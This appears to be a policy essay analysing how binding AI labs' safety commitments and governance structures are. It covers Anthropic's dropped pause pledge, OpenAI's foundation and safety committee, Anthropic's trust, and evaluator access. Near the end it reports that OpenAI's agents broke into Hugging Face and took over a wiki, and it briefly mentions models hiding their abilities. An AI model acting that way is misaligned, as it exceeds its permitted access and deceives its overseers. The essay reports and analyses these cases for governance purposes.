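Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It wrote that if careful labs stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful labs could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He saw no sense in one-sided commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

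Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had not worked as it had hoped. It had expected the evidence that a model had crossed one to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

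Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable governments was "currently not possible". This supports the change less than it seems to, because the standard Anthropic had expected to need next was one level below that, according to Williams and Freund. Karnofsky's argument was stronger. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the necessary security by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so much that the effect would be similar.

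Karnofsky thought the prospect of a long pause would also distort the company's judgement. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at between 40% and 60%, and a finding above 50% would force the company to pause for two years. The people writing the assessment would have a strong reason to settle on 45%. If no pause followed automatically, they could describe the risk as they saw it.

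Two weeks before version 3.0 came out, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for junior research work, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. That left real ambiguity to exploit. Removing the penalty is only one way to deal with this temptation. The decision could instead be given to someone who would lose nothing from a pause.

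Karnofsky had helped to invent this kind of policy in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He said he had mainly wanted to give companies a reason to work hard on safeguards and legislators something to copy, rather than to bring about voluntary pauses. By that measure, he thought the policy had partly succeeded. To meet the level 3 standard, teams across Anthropic had to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and he believed they would not have done this without the policy. He concluded that promises work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Although Karnofsky has a large financial interest in Anthropic through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei, his arguments can be judged on their merits.

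### How good is the collective-action defence?

The defence depends on how much one lab's pause would raise the risk from the others, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that three labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. If one lab pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. But the other two might gain the first lab's customers and staff, and race each other with less restraint. If this raised their risk to 3.5% each, the total would be about 6.9%, higher than without the pause. The pause would reduce the total only if their risk stayed below about 3% each.

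A pause therefore backfires only if it makes the remaining labs considerably more dangerous. Anthropic did not estimate this effect when it announced the change. The figures also omit the possible political effects of a pause. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that could have prompted others to act. But Karnofsky thought that, at least in the climate of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. He also thought a company is more persuasive when it proposes a truce while it is ahead.

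One reader of his post objected that "careful" describes a developer's behavior, not a permanent trait. A careful lab that races to keep up with a careless one stops being careful, which weakens the argument for keeping it in the race.

Mowshowitz pointed out that the old policy already let Anthropic continue if a less careful rival reached a dangerous threshold first, so the danger of falling behind cannot by itself explain the change. The new policy also lets Anthropic reach such a threshold before anyone else, without the safeguards it once considered necessary. A lab that is slightly ahead can still argue that its rivals would soon catch up, but each rival can make the same argument about that lab.

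Another objection is that Anthropic judged the pledge by the value of carrying it out, when it should have considered the effect of having made it. Carrying out a threat of nuclear retaliation may be pointless once the enemy's missiles have landed, but the threat can prevent the attack if the enemy believes it. Similarly, a pledge to pause might have influenced competitors if they had been sure that Anthropic would keep it even at great harm to itself. That could be true, but a pause doesn't threaten competitors, so the pledge could only have encouraged those who already wanted to slow down and were afraid to do so alone.

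### The people who relied on it

Much of the anger in February came from people who felt Anthropic had benefited from a promise it did not intend to be firm. Mowshowitz collected their complaints and the replies of Anthropic's staff. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. In 2023 one critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence in bold. After the change he said he had been describing where the lines were and had not claimed they would never move.

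Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. He thought the pledge had played some part in recruitment, but that talk of Anthropic not pushing forward the frontier of AI had mattered more. He denied that the company had meant to head off regulation, saying it had hoped legislators would copy the policy.

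Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or of who had made important plans because of those promises. Habryka's recollections and Hubinger's comments are better evidence of the promises than of plans based on them. Someone who took a job at Anthropic partly because of the pledge would find it hard to prove that the pledge was a reason.

The episode also bears on an older argument about Anthropic's honesty. In November 2025 the campaigner Mikhail Samin published a long list of statements that he said the company had made and later contradicted. He concluded that it was untrustworthy and urged its employees to press for stronger governance. One reader, who disclosed owning a large stake in OpenAI, replied that Samin should have distinguished deception from the changes of mind that lab leaders sometimes have to make, and said what standard he was applying.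 Another answered that intent mattered less than whether a lab would keep its commitments once it had a reason to break them. The withdrawal of the pledge three months later supports the second reader. It is good evidence that outsiders should not have planned around the promise, though it does little to show that anyone lied in 2023.

### Was the pledge ever binding?

The six questions for judging a restraint give similar answers for the pledge and for its replacement.

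| Question | The pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | The policy as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does it require? | Stopping if safeguards are inadequate, though Anthropic never fully defined the higher levels | Reports, goals, existing protections, and delay in a few situations |
| Who else can enforce it? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside, but the trust can demand a review and must approve some decisions |
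| Who can amend or waive it? | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust |
| Can the enforcer see a breach? | Mainly through Anthropic's own tests, which became ambiguous | Somewhat better than before, through Risk Reports that also cover some internal models |
| What follows a breach? | Criticism and perhaps resignations | The same |
| Has anyone used or tested it? | It led to the level 3 safeguards, but never to a pause | Trial reviews only, as of February |

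The pledge was a voluntary commitment with an unusually elaborate procedure. The need for board approval may have restrained an impatient chief executive, and Karnofsky pointed out that the rewrite took him a year of hard work. But nothing stopped Anthropic from withdrawing the pledge once its executives and directors agreed to do so.

The level 3 safeguards are evidence that the pledge constrained Anthropic. They took work from many teams and annoyed some customers, and the company built them anyway. Some critics still say that a commitment the company dropped when it became burdensome never constrained anything. Anthropic seems to have kept the pledge despite the inconvenience, until keeping it might have meant giving up its place at the frontier. One would expect this if its leaders cared about the promise, but only up to a point.

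Anthropic also withdrew the pledge before it required a pause, saying in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Mowshowitz gave it credit for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model. Williams and Freund, whose first reaction had been negative, came to a similar view. They thought that Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause by playing down its own contribution to the risk, or drop it and explain why, and they preferred the last. They also worried that Anthropic would be assessing itself, and that other companies would drop their commitments without adopting the new reports.

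### Would an enforceable pledge have been better?

If Anthropic had signed a contract in 2023 letting an independent body halt its training whenever it lacked the safeguards it had listed, some of the rules enforced would have been mistakes. Within about a year, Anthropic decided that the early signs of self-copying it had described did not need level 3 protection, but an enforcer who could not amend the list would have had to require it. The enforcer might also have stopped Anthropic for years while less careful labs went ahead. And a guaranteed penalty would have made it even more tempting to conclude that a model had not quite crossed the threshold.

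An enforceable pledge would also have had advantages. Anthropic would have had to start strengthening its security much earlier, because it could not have counted on changing the rule. Competitors, governments and recruits could have relied on the promise when making their own decisions.

A better design would probably have made the decision procedure harder to change than the rules themselves. The independent body could have decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, whether a rival's behaviour justified using the escape clause, and whether to approve any weakening of the rules. Anthropic could still have corrected its mistakes, but only by convincing someone who owned no shares in the company. This would not have guaranteed a pause, since the same body might have accepted the collective-action argument in February 2026. But its agreement would have been much better evidence that the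 argument was sound than Anthropic's own judgment.

Williams and Freund suggested more modest steps that Anthropic could have taken in version 3.0, such as guaranteeing a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. Neither step would have put Anthropic far behind its competitors, so the danger of pausing alone does not explain why the company left them out. They also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can keep the risk low, it should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei did call for binding legislation later in the year.

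### Sincere leaders and future costs

Anthropic's leaders may have meant the pledge in 2023, expected governments to follow, and later concluded in good faith that keeping it alone would do harm. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would look like by now. Even if the leaders were sincere, they still withdrew the pledge, and their belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier may have made that easier. Outsiders can't tell that reasoning from a commercial motive, because both are reasons to keep developing AI.

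After comparing the pledge with Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms, Mowshowitz had more hope that a lab would make a sacrifice for its principles now than that it would keep a promise to make one later. Anthropic's leaders could see roughly what they were risking when they refused the Pentagon's definite demand, but their promise to pause committed them to a future sacrifice that none of them could yet estimate, at a company that would by then be far larger and have far more to lose.

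## How far OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures bind their leaders

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because nobody who objected had the power to stop it. But the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI do answer to people with legal powers over them. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation chooses all of OpenAI's. How far these powers bind the leaders depends on whether the holders would use them and who could take them away.

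### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

In late 2024 OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, wrote that the company was seeking money at a $150 billion valuation and wanted a more ordinary corporate form, which would help it raise capital and let it give Sam Altman shares. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that early proposals would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants.

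OpenAI was not free to do this on its own, because state attorneys general supervise charities. The nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held its assets in California, so both states' attorneys general could challenge a deal that neglected its charitable purpose. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general then reviewed the revised plan, and that September they warned OpenAI's board about the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that the two offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

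The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025, after OpenAI had made concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that had opposed OpenAI's plans, counts 20 of them. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because SoftBank could cut its investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. An attorney general who is unhappy with OpenAI today can no longer threaten to hold up that deal and has to prove a breach in court.

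### What OpenAI promised California

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms. The most important for OpenAI's leaders are:

- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
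- The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

The memorandum's terms are binding in a way that Anthropic's pledge never was, because OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent and a San Francisco court settles any dispute about it.

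OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission is also stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law. A director of Anthropic could defend releasing a risky model as a reasonable balance between its dangers and its revenue, but a director of OpenAI who gave the revenue any weight would be breaking the company's charter. Not For Private Gain calls this rule the most important of the concessions.

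Proving a breach would be hard, though. A director who wanted the revenue could say that OpenAI needs money to stay ahead of less careful competitors, presenting a commercial motive as serving the mission. OpenAI also has not said publicly which decisions it counts as matters of "safety and security". If it classified a release date as a product decision, the rule might not apply.

### The chief executive and the safety committee

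Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The OpenAI Foundation's committee can overrule that decision.

One clause of the memorandum gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, and another gives it authority to halt a release. These powers could have different effects. If a release needs approval, the model is held back until the committee approves it, but if the committee can only halt a release, the model goes out unless the committee acts in time. The details are in a separate contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI has not published. The Preparedness Framework does not resolve this either. As of September 2026, OpenAI had last updated it before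 the restructuring, so it did not mention the power to stop a deployment, which the states had secured.

The committee has used its authority. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is better evidence than either company's documents can provide, because it shows that the committee can change a release date. But Kolter did not describe a case in which Altman wanted to go ahead and the committee refused, so his testimony does not show what would happen if they disagreed.

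Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to play a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Two formal requests are consistent with that, but judging how active the committee has been would require knowing how many models it reviewed.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation's independence from the company depends on its directors, and nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board. Only Kolter and Paul Christiano do not. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority, removing the company's directors takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four others to vote to remove their own colleagues or themselves.

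A director who sits on both boards knows the business, which would help with the information problem OpenAI's board had in 2023. The memorandum requires these directors to take yearly training on their separate duties to each board. But someone who has just approved a product as a company director is poorly placed to then question it as a Foundation director. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that two directors who joined both boards in the past year, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent customers of OpenAI.

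Kolter and Christiano also face financial considerations, even if neither gains personally from a release. The Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September, and its future grants depend on that value. A director could sincerely believe that a profitable release would pay for a great deal of medical research. Aprill said of the Foundation's directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

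The same directors could also give away the Foundation's control of the company. That control comes from a special class of stock. The California Attorney General agreed that the Foundation's board would decide whether to give it up. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar right to advance notice of major changes in governance. Notice gives an attorney general time to decide whether to go to court, where charity law may offer grounds to object, but it does not include the power to veto a change. OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing, which could be the first serious test of these terms.

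### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has no agreement of this kind with a state. Its main structural check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control the election of the other directors through a single share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports from the final prospectus that the trust elects four of the seven directors, but that one of those four seats requires additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own.

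The founders therefore cannot vote out most of the board, which is a real difference from Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg's votes decide every seat. But the trustees are further from a release decision than OpenAI's safety committee is. The prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought Dario Amodei was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to do the following:

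1. Learn of the plan while there was still time to act.
2. Persuade the directors they had elected to intervene, or replace them.
3. Rely on those directors to overrule Amodei or dismiss him.
4. Hope that the staff and the other founders accepted the result.

OpenAI's committee could go straight to ordering a halt to the release. Anthropic's trust has some narrower powers, such as demanding an outside review of a Risk Report. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the charter in force shortly before the listing also required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could also block important decisions,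 under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

Until recently, the trust's right to elect a majority of the board had mostly not produced one. The trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026 and appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April. Jay Kreps, another of its directors, resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, including Amodei, who as chief executive could break a tie under the charter. If the other two directors not elected by the trust had backed him, he could have overruled all the trust's directors, even though the trust is meant to check him. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat, but the five-month vacancy does not prove that anyone wanted this outcome.

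### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, describes a safeguard that let a supermajority of stockholders act against the trust. The required supermajority would rise over time, because the company would gain experience and because commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic did not publish the safeguard's full terms. When loops examined the charter in October 2026, it contained no way for stockholders to override the trust without its consent. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares also required that consent. Any power to override the trust therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which was not public.

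Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The S-1 creates a class of stock for employees other than the founders, with votes only on certain limited matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to use such stock to break ties on some corporate issues. The filing also provides for the possibility that the trust's stock ceases to exist. Anthropic wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

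None of this establishes that outside investors kept their own power to end the trust, so it cannot be relied on. If they did keep it, its value depends on how Anthropic counts the votes. If ending the trust takes two-thirds of all general votes, public stockholders, who together hold 49.9% of them, could not succeed without the founders. If only the ordinary Class A shares count, investors might succeed alone, but the founders would still have votes because they own about a tenth of the company. Amazon and Google, which hold 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, would have no vote in either case because their shares carry none on general matters.

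The founders' and employees' role in a vote to overrule Anthropic's trust matters more to the public than the investors' role, because it gives the people the trust checks a way to weaken it. The trust still counts as a binding check, since the founders cannot weaken it alone. But the employees whose agreement they need work for them and own shares in the company. Under similar conditions in 2023, OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against his board. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since many joined because of its concern with safety, and a proposal to overrule the trust would alarm some of them. In that case the vote would protect the trust, though this protection would be weakest against popular founders with a persuasive argument.

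The trust may also become more important over time. Its stock does not expire, whereas the founders' special share lapses once too few of them remain. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any investor trying to take over the seats the trust does not fill.

### The two structures side by side

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
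| What does it require? | Directors may consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security | Directors must balance profit, affected people and the mission |
| Who else can enforce it? | The safety committee, the Foundation's board and California's attorney general | The trust, by changing directors, and stockholders with a large enough stake |
| Who can amend or waive it? | OpenAI and California together, but the Foundation's board can give up its control after notice | Several parties must agree to most changes, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
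| Can the enforcer see a breach? | The committee's chair gets the same regular information as the company's directors | The trustees get notice of some events and otherwise depend on directors and managers |
| What follows a breach? | A halted release, the removal of directors or a court case | New directors, who could then dismiss the chief executive |
| Has anyone used or tested it? | The committee has formally requested two delays, apparently without opposition | The trust has elected directors, but has not publicly confronted the leadership |

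OpenAI is under the stronger legal restraint on any single release, because its committee can veto the release directly and a public official can enforce the terms. The people overseeing Anthropic are more independent, because its founders and managers do not sit on its trust, whereas most of OpenAI's Foundation directors also sit on the company's board. Neither advantage makes up for the company's weakness, since OpenAI's veto is of little use if the people who hold it share the company's outlook, and Anthropic's trustees may be too far from a decision to affect it.

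### When guardians do too little

Directors or trustees who can put a mission above profit, and whom investors did not choose, are often called mission guardians. The usual objection is that they will give way to commercial pressure. Lévesque makes the broadest version of this objection in work published by the AI Now Institute, which finds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all follow the market in the end. All three need enormous amounts of capital. On this view, even people with the legal right to enforce a mission will give way, because the companies they run cannot survive without investors.

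Only stockholders can sue Google's or Anthropic's directors over their duties, but at OpenAI a public official can act on behalf of the people the charity exists to benefit. OpenAI fought over these terms for a year, which suggests that legal form matters. But Lévesque's claim is about what companies do, and two uncontested delays are not enough to refute it. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is better evidence against it, though the company's leaders, not its trust, seem to have been responsible for that refusal.

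Dependence on money is easiest to see in Anthropic's contracts. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. If the trust elected four directors who wanted to pause, they would inherit these bills, and a long pause would reduce the sales needed to pay them. Suppliers have no votes, but their contracts give them rights if Anthropic misses its rent. Nobody has shown that a supplier has used such rights to influence the company. The listing gave Anthropic about $117 billion, more than enough to cover that year's commitments, so its directors may be freer to accept a short delay now than when they had to please investors in the next funding round.

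The way Anthropic's trustees are chosen gives more reason for doubt. The company's founders helped choose the first trustees, and sitting trustees now choose new ones. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment, and that committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on the committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes the company a "controlled company". A structure meant to keep the founders in check has therefore allowed one of them to join the committee.

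Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected how he acted as a trustee. But Anthropic's requirement that trustees have no financial interest in the company does not stop them from hoping for a senior post there. Requiring former trustees to wait several years before working for the company would help.

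Another possible weakness is the trustees' lack of expertise in AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The trustees could recognise a dishonest chief executive, and Stubbs has experience judging technical evidence. But in a dispute over whether a new model was hiding its abilities, they would probably have to rely on Anthropic's own experts.

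Kolter gives OpenAI's committee more relevant knowledge, but its members work part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though it had hired people to give away money. The memorandum requires the company to supply, without charge, the staff and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore insist on having its own safety experts. If it has not done so, this is more likely because it does not want to than because it lacks the power.

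### When guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter (2026), two Harvard scholars, make the opposite complaint in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. They describe guardians as "agents without principals" because guardians can spend investors' money on a mission and nobody can replace them for doing it badly. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but it has no similar way to measure benefit to humanity, so guardians may follow their own interpretation of the mission even when it makes no sense to anyone else. Fried and Reiter worry that guardians will cause "double trouble" by harming investors and achieving the opposite of what they intended.

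Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream company known for its progressive politics. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, would protect the brand's social mission. Unilever controlled finance and operations, and for about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

In July 2021 the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, and her fellow directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers boycotted Unilever in response, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and years of litigation followed. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.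 In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, so the directors lost even the power they had before the dispute to refuse to renew the licence when it ran out.

Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's board in 2023 as a second case. By their account, its directors risked wiping out the investors to protect the mission, but Altman returned, nearly all the directors left, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start possible competitors. This reading fits poorly with the outside review, which found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It is also unclear how many of those researchers would have stayed if the board had not acted. The general point still holds, because a board that removes a leader but cannot keep him out can leave him stronger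 than before.

Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes, so the paper's account of events deserves a careful reading. The sample is also tiny. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have ever had guardians with a mission so sharply opposed to investors' interests, and at one of them, Anthropic, the guardians have not failed. They exclude companies such as Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, because its controlling foundation has much the same goals as its investors.

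The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI can also support the opposite conclusion, that guardians should have more effective power. At Ben & Jerry's, Unilever brought about the reverse of what the guardians wanted by giving the licensee permanent rights. At OpenAI, staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision. In both cases the guardians had enough formal power to start a conflict but not enough effective power to win it. Guardians in that position can do a lot of damage while protecting nothing. Taking away some of their power is one way to avoid this, and making sure their decisions hold is another.

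### Letting investors remove the guardians

In May 2026, before Anthropic's listing changed who votes, Fried and Reiter attributed Anthropic's escape from a similar disaster to a "kill switch", the power of a large majority of investors to dismiss the guardians. They favoured the switch as protection for investors, but said they did not know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were easier to remove. They also accepted that a switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

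An example with invented figures shows how the two risks are connected. Suppose careful guardians halt ten releases. Six halts each prevent harm worth 100, and four are mistakes that each forgo benefits worth 50, so society's net gain is 600 − 200 = 400. Suppose careless guardians also halt ten releases, but only two halts are justified and eight are mistakes. The net result is then 200 − 400 = −200, a loss. The table shows what happens if investors can overturn a halt by removing the guardians.

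| | No switch | Investors overturn half of all halts | Investors overturn a quarter of justified halts and three-quarters of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful guardians | +400 | +200 | +400 |
| Careless guardians | −200 | −100 | +50 |

If investors are equally likely to overturn a mistake and a justified halt, their switch halves both the damage that careless guardians do and the good that careful ones do. Investors in this example must be three times as likely to overturn a mistake as a justified halt for the switch to leave society no worse off when guardians are careful.

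It is a lot to expect investors to tolerate a halt. A justified halt costs them as much revenue as a mistaken one, and most of the people it protects own no shares in the company. Investors would lose heavily in some catastrophes, so they have a reason to tolerate a halt when the danger is obvious. They have much less reason when the evidence is disputed, which is when guardians matter most. Guardians would know this in advance, and one who expects to be removed for halting a release may not try. The power to remove guardians can therefore prevent a halt without being used.

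Anthropic's rising threshold was a sensible attempt to handle the trade-off. It made trustees fairly easy to remove while they were inexperienced and their mistakes would do the public little harm, and harder to remove as the models became more dangerous. Another solution would be to let someone who does not profit from a release decide whether to remove trustees. A court, for instance, could have the power to remove trustees who had clearly abandoned their purpose, but not to remove them because a delay was expensive. This would not protect investors from an honest but foolish decision, and no arrangement can fully do that while also protecting the public from investors.

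Fried and Reiter also advise regulators not to rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily, a conclusion that does not depend on the switch. If only one or two labs have guardians, a release they block may simply become an opportunity for a competitor that has none.

### Protecting the people who do the testing

Even a well-intentioned board needs information from staff who are not afraid to provide it. Caputo argued that OpenAI's experience in 2023 showed the limits of making only the board independent. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework he examined, OpenAI's leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, and nothing protected its members from dismissal. If the team testing models found a danger but the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend taking no action. The board was supposed to oversee the chief executive but relied on information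 from people the chief executive had chosen.

Caputo modeled his remedy on independent US agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president cannot dismiss them at will, and the Fed pays its costs from interest on the securities it owns. An AI lab could copy this by requiring the board to approve appointments to the safety teams, protecting their members from dismissal without good cause, and paying for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth.

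Anthropic's trustees do badly by this standard because they serve renewable one-year terms, so a trustee who annoys the others could lose their seat within months. The money set aside for safety work would also have to be truly separate. OpenAI's Foundation is rich, but most of its wealth is stock in the company it oversees, which is the opposite of what Caputo recommended. The Foundation could start by selling a small part of that stake to hire its own testers.

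Protected safety teams could delay harmless products, and a lab would find it hard to dismiss someone who was bad at the job. American courts have also become less willing to let agencies operate outside the president's control. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. This objection to independence is weaker at a company, because a president can claim that voters chose him to direct the government, while the head of an AI lab cannot. Caputo thought that labs would need outside regulation even with independent teams, because he considered democratic oversight a better way to serve humanity than companies' internal rules.

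## Whether directors, staff and outsiders can see what leaders do

Protecting a lab's safety testers from dismissal helps only if their findings reach someone who can act on them. Penalties also depend on detection. If outsiders notice one breach in ten and punish every one they notice, the penalty has to be more than ten times the leader's gain from a breach to deter it.

The company under scrutiny usually controls the information. Its models run on computers it owns or rents, it keeps the logs, and it employs the people who can interpret them. Someone there also decides which strange results count as incidents. A leader can keep directors ignorant without lying if nobody passes those results on.

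### Who can learn what

| | What they can learn | Who decides what they see | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | What managers report, and answers to questions they think to ask | Mostly managers, though directors can demand more | Each other, and officials if the law allows or requires it |
| Employees | Their own team's work and much internal discussion | Managers, who set access | Managers, the board and officials, with some legal protection |
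| Outside evaluators | The models, records and interviews in their contract | The company | The public, once the company has checked for confidential material |
| The public | Published reports, leaks, and what courts and investigators uncover | Mostly the company | Anyone |

Directors have the strongest rights to information, but they depend on others to tell them what to ask about. OpenAI's board, for example, learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. Employees as a group see the most, though no single employee sees everything.

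The terms evaluators accept affect what they can say. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results. METR had better terms the month before for a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR revealed, but they had no editorial control.

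*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. OpenAI has sometimes asked outsiders to review its methods instead of running their own tests, because few organisations outside the big labs have the equipment for large worst-case experiments. That is a sensible reason, but reviewers who see only the company's experiments can't find out what different ones would have shown.

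### Late discoveries and late disclosures

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary from people who help AI whistleblowers, says OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. In August, Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days. OpenAI answered some of Casar's questions, but Representative Casar's office (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs he wanted.

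In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki. The researchers who investigated it suggested that OpenAI had known by June and taken steps to cut off access, but the public learned about the wiki only in early September, from independent researchers. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had not disclosed such incidents. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that by the start of October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

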